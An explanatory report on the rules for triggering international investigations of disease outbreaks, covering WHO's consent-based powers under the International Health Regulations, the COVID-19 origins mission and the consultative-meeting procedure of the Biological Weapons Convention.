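# Who can start an international investigation of a biological event

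## What a triggering rule decides

An international investigation of a biological event is an inquiry from outside a country into what caused an outbreak of disease there. Most outbreaks don't need one, because local health authorities trace the source to stop the spread, and their findings are usually enough. But if an outbreak is unusual or happens in or near a war, or if other governments distrust the local account, someone needs the right to open an inquiry from outside. No single international body has that right for every kind of outbreak.

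Ordinary disease can raise this kind of suspicion. In 2023, Legionnaires' disease, a bacterial pneumonia, broke out in a Polish city through which humanitarian and military aid passed to Ukraine. Uganda had an Ebola outbreak the year before. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025) describes how both outbreaks prompted talk of deliberate release until careful work by local agencies showed a natural origin. A government that other states already suspected would have had a harder time persuading anyone with the same findings.

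Meanwhile the evidence decays, some of it within weeks. Patients recover or die, cleaners disinfect buildings, and farmers or officials destroy sick animals. Antibodies in the blood last longer, but they wane too. Axios' *WHO experts* (2021) reported that the scientists who had studied the origins of COVID-19 for the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that this waning means late sampling yields "diminishing returns". Scimex's *Origins of SARS-CoV-2* quotes the same scientists as saying that any further delay would make some of the studies "biologically impossible".

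Governments may spend that time arguing over whether the outbreak is a health matter or a security matter, and the two kinds of inquiry differ. Epidemiologists start by assuming that a disease arose naturally and do not look for a culprit, according to *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems*. Finding the culprit is a main purpose of forensic investigations. International mandates follow the same division. WHO assesses natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks. The *Joint Assessment Mechanism White Paper* (2021), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, places outbreaks of unknown origin at the "seam" between them. Which body has the mandate therefore depends on the cause of the outbreak, which nobody yet knows.

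### The six questions

A triggering rule is the rule that settles who may start an inquiry, on what evidence, by whose decision and by what deadline. Taken apart, it has to answer six questions:

1. Who may ask for an inquiry?
2. About what kind of event?
3. On how much evidence?
4. Who decides whether the inquiry goes ahead?
5. Can the host state refuse?
6. What happens if nobody has acted by the deadline?

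The host state is the state where investigators would have to work. It may be the state under suspicion, or it may be the victim of an attack and want investigators to come. Host consent is its agreement to let them in, given either in advance by joining a treaty or case by case.

The choice of who may request an investigation matters because the government that knows the most about an event can also have the most to hide. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later, as Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) relate in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. A rule that let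 only the affected state request an investigation would have produced none at Sverdlovsk. But an accused government might also request one to refute the allegation, as Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) point out in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*.

A triggering rule can leave the decision to investigate to a single official or a council vote, or it can require no decision at all. A host state's advance consent does not guarantee access. It makes a later refusal a breach of the treaty, which may have consequences for the state, but border guards can still turn the investigators back.

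Finally, a deadline is effective only if the rule specifies what happens when it passes. Otherwise, a council that would be embarrassed to reject a request can postpone its meeting until the samples are useless. The rule can either let the request lapse or start the inquiry by default, and that choice can matter more than the number of days allowed.

### Why biology makes the event and the evidence hard to define

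An outbreak is natural if it arises without human intervention, as when a virus passes from animals to people. It is accidental if a pathogen escapes by mistake from a laboratory or through a badly made vaccine. It is deliberate if somebody releases a pathogen to do harm. The distinction is easy to state, so a lawyer drafting a triggering rule might expect to base the rule on it.

That fails for disease, as a comparison with chemical weapons shows. A team investigating an alleged chemical attack has to confirm that a chemical agent is present at the site. Bacteria, viruses and biological toxins occur in nature, so finding one at the site does not by itself distinguish an attack from an accident or a natural outbreak, as Jakob and colleagues explain. Even among the "category A" agents, which American health authorities rank highest as potential weapons of terror, all but smallpox occur in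 nature, according to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*.

An agent's rarity is also a poor guide to whether an outbreak is deliberate. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* gives the example of the Rajneesh sect, which used a quite common *Salmonella* in its attacks, while Ebola, which is on every list of dangerous agents, has caused large natural outbreaks.

The genome doesn't settle the question either. Signs of genetic engineering would fit an attack and an escape from a laboratory doing legitimate research equally well. A pathogen altered in a laboratory could also be mistaken for a natural one, because Dhawan and colleagues note that a pathogen picks up natural-looking genetic markers when researchers pass it repeatedly through animals. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* therefore warns against treating genomic data alone as proof of an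 accident or an attack.

Investigators can look for signs of how an event began. Brackmann and colleagues list several that point towards a deliberate origin: first cases that are far apart but caused by genetically near-identical agents, unusually high death rates, or an agent unexpected for the place or season. For accidents, Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community. They studied seven well-documented leaks closely and found between 13 and 19 recurring indicators in each.

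The count is high, but the researchers identified the indicators in retrospect and present them as a way to form hypotheses about an outbreak, not to establish its origin. All seven outbreaks were laboratory cases, so the count cannot show how many of the same signs a natural outbreak would display. Retrospective analysis can also take decades. An influenza strain that had been extinct among humans reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977, but the theory of a laboratory release did not win wide acceptance until 2009–2010.

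A triggering rule has to cope with events of unknown origin, which are outbreaks that could be natural, accidental or deliberate on the evidence available. If the rule covers only alleged attacks, the requesting state has to make a grave accusation before it has the means to support one, while investigators admitted under a rule that covers only health events have no mandate to ask about intent. A rule can be worded more widely. In negotiations over an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and holding such weapons, members discussed allowing an investigation at short notice at a member's request. It could have covered a suspect facility, an alleged use of biological weapons or, as NTI describes it, "a suspicious outbreak of disease". The negotiations collapsed in 2001.

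A triggering rule also decides how much evidence a request must include. A high standard requires the requesting state to already have much of the evidence the investigation is meant to find, most of which is on the host state's territory. If the standard is low, governments can easily make spurious allegations, which Jakob and colleagues warn can still raise tension between states.

Guidance from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for requests to the Secretary-General illustrates a moderate standard. UNODA's *Appendix I* asks the state to describe what raised its suspicion (for example, an outbreak of a disease not normally found in the area), including the time, location and sequence of events. It also asks for a tentative conclusion about the alleged attack. Naming a possible perpetrator is optional, and the state needs to supply all this information only "as far as possible".

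### Starting an inquiry, entering a country, assigning blame

The power to investigate a biological event includes at least the right to start an inquiry, the right to enter a country and the power to assign blame. A body can hold any of these without the others.

Investigators fairly often open an inquiry but cannot enter the country concerned. In 1981 and 1982 the Secretary-General opened inquiries into American allegations that communist forces had used chemical and toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The accused governments all refused to cooperate, so the experts could not work at the sites, and they reached no definite conclusion. Independent experts later judged that the "yellow rain" in the allegations probably had a natural cause. NTI concludes from these inquiries that investigators need to begin while the forensic evidence is fresh and to have full access to sites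 and victims.

The experts who wrote the UN's guidelines for such investigations in 1989 treated starting an investigation and entering a state's territory as separate questions. According to the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), which contains their report, they debated how to define conditions that would make an on-site investigation "an obligatory consequence". Separately, they debated how to get the strongest possible commitment from states to receive one, while respecting their sovereignty. They concluded that any state should permit an investigation on its territory if asked. But they recognised that accepting the guidelines was up to the Secretary-General and the states affected, and they offered all their proposals only as recommendations.

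Investigators need a separate mandate to assign blame. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, UN experts confirmed that chemical weapons had been used repeatedly against Iran. Others, including Western governments and the Security Council, then named Iraq as the perpetrator. WHO has wanted even less involvement in assigning blame. According to *Public health round-up*, it insisted in August 2021 that the search for the origins of COVID-19 should not be an exercise in attributing blame.

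A host state may well admit a team that will only establish facts but refuse one that will name culprits, so a narrow mandate can help investigators gain access. It may not protect the host much, though, because the facts alone can show who was responsible. If outside scientists had been able to show in 1979 that the anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a military plant, that finding would have implicated the Soviet Union even if they had not named it.

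### Automatic triggers and votes

An automatic trigger is a rule under which a valid request, or stated facts, start an inquiry without a further decision to approve it.

If the trigger is automatic on request, an inquiry begins when an entitled state submits a request in the proper form. Somebody checks the form, but nobody judges whether an inquiry would be wise. The rules on who may ask and what a request must contain are therefore the only way to screen out bad requests.

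If certain facts trigger an investigation automatically, no state has to request one. Under a hypothetical treaty, an inquiry might begin once two reference laboratories in different countries have confirmed the same non-native strain of plague within 14 days. This spares governments the awkwardness of accusing a neighbour. But somebody must still certify that the facts are present, and the vaguer the facts, the more that certification resembles a decision. The experts of 1989, for example, agreed that an investigation should follow whenever "evaluation of the information" showed that it was warranted, but the Secretary-General would do the evaluating.

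When a council decides, whether members vote to approve an inquiry or to block it matters as much as the size of the majority required. In a green-light vote, an inquiry starts only if enough members approve it. In a red-light vote, a requested inquiry goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

Suppose a treaty has a council of 15 members, none with a veto, and a decision needs nine votes. A state called Northland asks for an inquiry into a plague outbreak in neighbouring Southland. Six members want the inquiry and four oppose it. The other five trade with both countries and abstain.

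| | Question put to the council | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-light vote | Shall the inquiry start? | 9 to start it | 6 | No inquiry |
| Red-light vote | Shall the council stop the inquiry? | 9 to stop it | 4 | Inquiry goes ahead |

The 15 members hold the same opinions in both rows, but an abstention helps Southland under the green-light rule and Northland under the red-light rule. With a threshold of nine, the two procedures give the same result only if at least nine members openly take the same side. Otherwise, they give opposite results.

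Southland's diplomatic task also changes. It can defeat a green-light vote if seven members withhold their support, which they can do by staying silent, but to win a red-light vote it needs nine members willing to go on record against an inquiry.

Raising the number of votes needed to stop an inquiry brings a red-light vote closer to an automatic trigger. If the threshold is 12 of the council's 15 votes, Northland's inquiry goes ahead as long as at least four members decline to vote against it. If the threshold is all 15 and Northland sits on the council, the inquiry is automatic in practice, because stopping it would require Northland to vote against its own request. If the council fails to meet before the deadline, the inquiry can still proceed under a red-light rule but not under a green-light rule.

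Neither a vote nor an automatic trigger carries investigators across Southland's border, unless Southland has consented or some other rule overrides its refusal.

### The four existing routes

WHO can look into an outbreak as a health event with the host state's agreement. It does so under the International Health Regulations, its binding rules on reporting and responding to health events that may spread between countries. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can request a formal consultative meeting under Article V, at which member states discuss a compliance concern. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI that another member has broken the treaty, and the Council may then decide to investigate. Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, under a standing authority called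 the Secretary-General's Mechanism.

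## The World Health Organization: inquiry by agreement with the host

WHO is usually the first international body to hear of an outbreak, and it can start asking questions without anyone making an accusation. Its authority comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. These countries must report certain events and answer WHO's questions about them, but they don't have to let investigators into the country.

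The current Regulations date from 2005 and were shaped largely by SARS, a severe respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. The older rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended on what governments chose to report. A WHO team that reached Beijing in March 2003 had to wait until 2 April for permission to travel to Guangdong, the province where the disease had started. In the 2005 revision, member states extended the rules to any event that might spread disease internationally and allowed WHO to act on unofficial reports. They did not guarantee WHO teams access, so a government may still keep a team in its capital or out of the country.

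Under the Regulations, WHO can also take up an outbreak before anyone knows whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. The current text, which appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines a disease as an illness "irrespective of origin or source". But the Regulations' purpose is a public health response, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures, so a team's mandate does not cover questions of intent.

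### What the host state must report

The process normally begins with the state where the event occurs. Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, that state "shall assess" events on its territory and "shall notify" WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if an event may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

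Officials make the assessment with a flow chart in Annex 2, called the decision instrument. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

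Suppose the plague in Southland, the imaginary country accused by its neighbour Northland, is pneumonic plague, a form that spreads through the air. Annex 2 lists it among the diseases that officials must always assess with the four questions. If people are dying of it and the country has had no plague for decades, the first two answers are yes and Southland has to notify the WHO. However, Southland's own officials answer the questions, and nobody outside the country reviews their reasoning. If they record the deaths as ordinary pneumonia, they may never answer yes to a second question.

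The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO also starts only when the assessment ends. Annex 1, which lists the capacities that every country must maintain, gives national authorities 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events. A government can therefore meet both deadlines and still take three days to notify WHO after national authorities receive a report.

Articles 7 and 8 cover cases that Article 6 might miss. Under Article 7, a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency "shall provide" WHO with all relevant public health information, again whatever the event's origin. A state with too little information to complete the flow chart "should" keep WHO informed and consult it under Article 8.

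### Unofficial reports, verification and the offer of help

Governments sometimes don't report, so under Article 9 WHO "may take into account" information from other sources, such as news reports, doctors or laboratories. Other governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they have evidence of a risk abroad in the form of infected travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods crossing a border. If a sick traveller from Southland turns up in a Northland hospital, Northland can prompt WHO to ask Southland about plague, but Northland has no right under the Regulations to demand an investigation.

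Before WHO acts on an unofficial report, it "shall consult with and attempt to obtain verification from" the state concerned. It may keep its source confidential only with good reason. Under Article 10, WHO "shall request" verification, and the state "shall verify and provide" an initial reply and any available public health information within 24 hours.

The Regulations define verification as the provision of information by the state to WHO "confirming the status of an event", so the government in question does the verifying. In arms control, by contrast, verification generally means that outsiders check what a government has declared. The Regulations define inspection to cover only examinations carried out by the country's own competent authority or under its supervision.

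The next step is the closest the Regulations come to a field investigation. Once WHO learns of a possible international emergency, it "shall offer to collaborate" with the state in assessing the risk of spread and the adequacy of control measures. The offer may include international support for on-site assessments, which the national authorities would conduct. Under Article 13, WHO can send international teams of experts at the state's request or after the state has accepted an offer.

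| Article | Who acts | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Host state | "shall notify" | Duty, within 24 hours of its own assessment |
| 9 | WHO | "may take into account" | Freedom to use unofficial reports |
| 10(1) | WHO | "shall request" | Duty to seek verification |
| 10(2) | Host state | "shall verify and provide" | Duty to reply within 24 hours |
| 10(3) | WHO | "shall offer to collaborate" | Duty to make an offer, which the host may decline |
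| 10(4) | WHO | "should share" | Recommended step if the host declines |
| 12 | Director-General | "shall determine" | Decision on an emergency, without host consent |
| 13(3) | WHO | "shall collaborate" | Duty that arises only once the host has asked or agreed |

The duties in the table concern information. WHO can only make an offer when the work would bring outsiders into a country, and none of the articles gives it a right of entry.

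### Declaring an emergency

The Director-General, WHO's chief executive, does have one considerable power that the host state cannot block. Under Article 12, he or she "shall determine" whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General must first consult the host state. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts considers the question under Article 49, and the state may present its case. The Director-General makes the final decision after receiving the committee's advice. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the present Director-General, declared mpox an emergency although nine of his advisers opposed the step and six supported it.

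The Regulations already allow one official to act alone, on incomplete evidence and against a government's wishes. But a declaration doesn't start an inquiry into the cause of an outbreak. It leads to temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and border controls, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". WHO also "may offer" the state further assistance, but the host can decline this offer too.

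### What WHO can do when the host declines

If a state turns down an offer of collaboration, WHO should share what it knows with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk", under Article 10(4). It should also continue to encourage the state to accept and take its views into account. Article 11 otherwise bars WHO from making notified information generally available to other states until, for example, it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread.

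In September 2019 WHO made public its difficulty in getting information from Tanzania about a suspected Ebola case. On 10 September it had received unofficial reports that a patient who had died in Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, was suspected of having Ebola, and then that a test had been positive. Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola cases, but it did not provide the clinical data or send samples abroad for confirmation. On 21 September WHO described the exchange in a public notice and said the lack of official information made the risk hard to assess. Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain the notice.

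Publicity of this kind warns other countries, and a government that fears for its tourism or trade may cooperate to limit the damage. But publicity is a weak means of gaining access, because a government that expects an investigation to find something worse than the rumours will probably still refuse one.

### How the COVID-19 mission started

WHO first learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the health commission in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases occurred. It asked China for verification the next day. China had 24 hours to respond but sent information on 3 January 2020, two days after the request. Tedros declared an international emergency on 30 January. WHO had followed the steps of the Regulations up to this point, but the inquiry into the origin of the virus started differently.

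The inquiry began in the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. Australia's government had called for an independent investigation in April, and its prime minister had suggested giving health inspectors powers like those of weapons inspectors. On 18 May China announced duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley. China attributed the duties to an anti-dumping case opened in 2018, but many Australians saw them as punishment for requesting an investigation. Whatever the motive, other governments could see that making such a request might lead to trade losses.

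The Assembly adopted a milder text by consensus on 19 May, with China's support. It asked the Director-General to keep working with countries and two other international agencies to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from, and how it reached people. This work could include "scientific and collaborative field missions". The resolution thus assumed a natural origin. It set no deadline for starting a mission and did not commit any country to granting access.

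WHO and China then had to agree on what the mission would do. Two WHO experts went to China in July, and the terms of reference are dated 31 July, although WHO did not publish them until November. The terms divided the work into a first phase of short-term studies and a longer second phase. Chinese scientists were to carry out much of the first phase, while the international team would "augment, rather than duplicate" existing work. Both sides had to agree on the team's final composition.

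A host country could delay a mission's entry even after agreeing to it. On 5 January 2021, with two team members already travelling, Tedros complained publicly that China had not finalised the permissions for the team's arrival. The team reached Wuhan on 14 January and spent the first two weeks of its four-week stay in quarantine, which left only two weeks for site visits. By then the Huanan market, which many of the earliest known patients had visited, had been closed for nearly thirteen months.

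| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of the Wuhan cases | – |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO requests verification | 1 |
| 3 January 2020 | China sends information | 2 |
| 30 January 2020 | Director-General declares an emergency | 27 |
| 19 May 2020 | Assembly asks for work on the origin | 110 |
| 31 July 2020 | Date of the terms of reference | 73 |
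| 14 January 2021 | Team arrives in Wuhan | 167 |
| 10 February 2021 | Mission ends | 27 |
| 16 July 2021 | WHO proposes a second phase | 156 |
| 22 July 2021 | China rejects the proposal | 6 |

The origins mission arrived 240 days after the resolution and 380 days after the first signal. Travel restrictions account for some of the delay, but WHO had gained access much faster for its earlier joint mission on the outbreak response. Tedros and China's leaders agreed on 28 January 2020 that foreign experts should come, and that mission started work 19 days later, on 16 February. The most likely explanation is that the response mission offered China help and a chance to show what it was doing well, while the search for an origin offered it mainly risk.

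On 30 March 2021, when WHO published the team's findings, fourteen governments including the United States, Britain and Japan complained in a joint statement that the study had started late and lacked complete original data and samples. They could not invoke any rule to start another study. The second phase again depended on WHO proposing it and China accepting.

Tedros presented the proposal to member states on 16 July. It included audits of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first known cases, which the first phase had not covered. Six days later Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, calling it disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science. China did not breach the Regulations by refusing, because Articles 10 and 13 allow the host to decline. Later that year WHO set up a standing scientific advisory group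 on the origins of new pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that China had still not shared much of the information the group had asked for, including details of work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan.

Some evidence would have been lost even if an inquiry could have started sooner. The authorities closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020, the day after WHO first heard of the cases, and foreign investigators could not have arrived in time under any plausible rule. A deadline would have helped most with evidence that lasts for weeks or months, such as antibodies in the blood of early patients and traders. It would have helped little with the laboratory audits, because China refused to allow them.

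### What the amendments of 2025 change

Member states adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024, and these entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. The main changes relevant to starting an inquiry are to the verbs in two provisions. In Article 10(4), which covers WHO sharing information when a state declines its help, "may" became "should", as WHO's marked-up text shows. Article 8 previously permitted states to keep WHO informed about events too unclear to assess, and now recommends that they do so.

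The United States proposed a stricter version in January 2022, in a document that WHO put before the Assembly. If a host had not accepted WHO's offer within 48 hours, the offer would have counted as rejected, and WHO would have had to share its information with other states immediately. The proposal would still not have let investigators in, but it would have settled what happens when a government doesn't answer. Under the adopted text, a host can leave the offer open for weeks without formally refusing it, and WHO has to judge when silence amounts to a refusal.

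The package also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and is overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure as any other international emergency, and it brings no additional power to investigate. A new committee of states will promote implementation of the Regulations and assist governments, but it cannot penalise them. Article 3(4) still affirms states' "sovereign right to legislate" on health, though they should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they do so.

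Eleven states rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them did so because they needed parliamentary approval before accepting new obligations. One of the seven was Germany, whose cabinet approved the necessary bill on 16 July 2025, according to the Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The ministry maintains that the changes do not affect German sovereignty and that WHO's recommendations remain non-binding.

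The US government rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on principle. The US health department claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that they would allow WHO to order "global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. WHO Director-General Tedros replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies", according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. The US government had welcomed the same amendments a year earlier, under a different president, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024).

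WHO counted 182 of 196 parties as being under the amended text. The total of 196 leaves out Palestine, which joined in December 2025. Eleven states had rejected the amendments, and three others, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, had a later start date of 19 September 2026 because they had earlier rejected a change to the timetable. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reported that Canada has since accepted the amendments, which took effect there on 19 May 2026. The older wording applies to any state that still rejects them, so WHO "may" rather than "should" tell other states when that state declines its help. The practical difference is small because both versions give WHO discretion without a right of entry.

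### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force, although WHO describes it as a legally binding instrument. It covers pandemic prevention and the supply of vaccines, tests and treatments. It has no procedure for opening an inquiry into the origin of an outbreak, and it relies on the Director-General's decision under Article 12 of the Regulations to establish that there is an emergency.

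The negotiators were careful about sovereignty. The draft of 21 February from WHO (2025) opens by recognising that states bear "the primary responsibility for the health and well-being of their peoples". Article 3 of the agreement lists states' sovereign right to legislate among its principles. Under Article 22, the agreement cannot be read as letting WHO "impose vaccination mandates" or "implement lockdowns", a passage that even Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes. The same article denies WHO's secretariat any authority to require a party to take specific actions. Admitting a team of investigators would be such an action, so the agreement could not be used to order a country to admit one.

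Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The annex would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return when others use these to develop vaccines and drugs. Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and three more will follow in January, February and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that they aim to put the annex before the Assembly in May 2027. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it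 enters into force.

The annex could still help an inquiry, because if a country shares samples and sequences early, laboratories elsewhere can look for unusual features without sending anybody to the site. But the host would still control access to the records, animals and early patients that might establish how an outbreak began.

### Should WHO need the host's consent?

The main argument for consent is that WHO depends on governments for its early warnings. A health ministry that reports a strange cluster of pneumonia already risks travel bans and lost trade. If a report could also bring inspectors with a right to search laboratories, security officials would have a reason to delay or stop it, and other countries would lose days of preparation. The confidentiality rules in Article 11 rest on the same reasoning, since governments are more likely to share uncertain information if WHO will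 not immediately pass it on. WHO also runs vaccination and other health programmes in the countries it would inspect, and it could lose access for those too. Its insistence in 2021 that the search for the origins of COVID-19 was not about blame served to protect these relationships.

The objection to requiring the host's consent is that it can prevent an outside inquiry when one would be most valuable. A government responsible for an accident or an attack can refuse a mission, or accept one on terms that keep the team away from the relevant evidence. Governments with nothing to hide will often accept help, but their own investigators may well find the source anyway.

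If today's Regulations had applied when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, WHO could have picked up rumours of the deaths and asked the Soviet government to verify them. The government could have replied within 24 hours with its story of contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax in livestock does infect people, and declined WHO's offer of help. WHO could then have told other states what it had heard, but no one could have examined the victims or the military plant without Soviet permission.

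It is unclear how much WHO's reliance on consent encourages governments to report outbreaks. China was slow to report SARS in 2003, WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from a public notice, and Tanzania withheld data in 2019, though neither country faced any prospect of compulsory inspection. These cases show that requiring consent doesn't guarantee openness. They don't show how many governments that now report promptly would stop if WHO could inspect without consent, and even a few such decisions could do a lot of damage.

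The argument from early warning supports keeping WHO out of compulsory investigation, but it doesn't show that every other body should need the host's consent too. A separate body with inspection powers could leave WHO's relationship with health ministries largely intact. But if that body could use a notification to WHO as evidence for an inspection, a government with something to hide would have much the same reason not to notify WHO.

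## The Biological Weapons Convention: a right to a meeting

A government that suspects another of using disease as a weapon, or of preparing to, will get little help from WHO. If it belongs to the BWC, it can take its suspicion to the other members. But the BWC has no inspectors, and its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time posts. Under Article V, members have promised to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty's aims or its application. Over the years, they have developed that promise into a right to call a meeting.

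### How one member can call a meeting

The right to a meeting comes from the final declarations of the treaty's review conferences; the treaty text does not mention meetings. Members hold these conferences roughly every five years, and the declarations record how they have agreed to apply the treaty. In 1980 members recognised that any of them could request a consultative meeting open to all. In 1986 they agreed that such a meeting "shall be promptly convened" on request, and in 1991 they set deadlines.

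The requesting state writes to Britain, Russia and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official documents. The depositaries must inform all members immediately. They must hold an informal meeting of interested states within 30 days to settle the arrangements, and the formal consultative meeting must open within 60 days of the request. The states involved may try bilateral talks first, but they don't have to.

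Under Article V, one member's request is enough to require a meeting. Members don't vote on whether to hold it, and neither the depositaries nor the accused state can refuse the request. The procedures set no standard of evidence for the request. An Article VI complaint to the Security Council is more demanding on paper, since it should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity".

However, the request leads only to a discussion. The meeting may consider any problem with the treaty, suggest ways to clarify it, with help from technical experts if members wish, and start procedures at the United Nations. It has no investigators of its own, and no member has agreed in advance to admit any it might send. The BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004) records that members pledged in 1996 to cooperate fully with the UN Secretary-General's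 investigations of alleged use, but those are a separate route with their own rules.

Suppose Northland suspects that Southland's plague came from a weapons laboratory. It can get a meeting with Southland's diplomats in Geneva within two months. If Northland then proposes sending a team to the laboratory, Southland can block the proposal by objecting.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979: a private question and no meeting

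The anthrax escape at Sverdlovsk was the first serious test of Article V, and it came before members had agreed on any procedure for meetings. The outbreak began in April 1979, and reports reached the Western press over the following winter. On 17 March 1980 the United States privately raised its concern with the Soviet government, and the next day it made the inquiry public. The United States had intelligence reports and émigrés' accounts of many deaths near a military compound, which suggested that the victims had inhaled anthrax.

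The BWC's first review conference was then in its final week in Geneva. The Soviet government replied on 20 March that people had fallen ill from contaminated meat. The conference ended a day later with an agreed declaration that recognised the right to request a consultative meeting but did not mention the outbreak. The United States never used that right over Sverdlovsk. It kept pressing Moscow bilaterally for details, and no international inquiry followed.

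American officials had little reason to expect more from a wider meeting, which could not have compelled the Soviet Union to open the compound. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed an investigation by the Security Council. In 1988 Soviet doctors were still telling audiences in the United States that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and some scientists there found this plausible. Independent scientists reached the city only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military plant on 2 April 1979.

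Under the 1991 deadlines, members would have heard the American suspicion and the Soviet explanation within 60 days, but the Soviet Union would still have held the evidence they needed to choose between the two.

### Cuba, 1997: an insect and an aircraft

Cuba was the first state to request a formal consultative meeting. On 21 October 1996 a crop-spraying aircraft belonging to the US State Department crossed the island on an authorised route, and the crew of a Cuban airliner reported seeing it release a mist. In December farmers in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages potatoes, beans and other crops. When Cuba asked for an explanation, the United States said the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft visible to the airliner.

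Cuba did not accept this, and on 30 June 1997 it asked Russia, one of the treaty's depositaries, to call a meeting. The meeting opened in Geneva 56 days later, on 25 August, and lasted three days. Quinn (2022) reports in *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* that 75 members attended, along with three states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Cuba's case rested on the airliner crew's report and on the place and timing of the infestation. But the insect had already been spreading in the Caribbean and could have arrived on its own. The meeting could not settle an entomological question in three days, so it invited members to send written comments by late September, and twelve did. On 15 December the chairman, the British diplomat Ian Soutar, reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had prevented a definitive conclusion. According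 to a contemporary article by the British non-governmental organisation VERTIC, cited by Quinn, nobody could establish a "direct causal link" between the flight and the insects.

The depositaries kept to the timetable, so most of the time Soutar mentioned had passed before the procedure began. Cuba made its request 252 days after the flight, and the 60-day deadline runs from the request, not the event. Such a deadline cannot help a state that first spends months asking for a bilateral explanation, as Article V encourages it to do.

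### Russia, the United States and Ukraine, 2022

The second formal consultative meeting concerned laboratories rather than an outbreak. Russia had for years accused the United States of running military biological programmes in former Soviet republics. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia took the accusation to the Security Council three times by mid-May, and each time other members rebutted it.

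Russia then turned to Article V, according to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*. On 13 June it sent the United States a diplomatic note with what it called questions about the laboratories. The United States replied on 23 June that the note contained no questions, only assertions. Russia did not consider this a substantive answer, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

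| Date in 2022 | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Russia requests the meeting | 0 |
| 27 July | Informal meeting on arrangements | 28 |
| 26 August | Formal meeting opens for a brief procedural session | 58 |
| 5 September | Discussion of the allegations begins | 68 |
| 9 September | Discussion ends | 72 |

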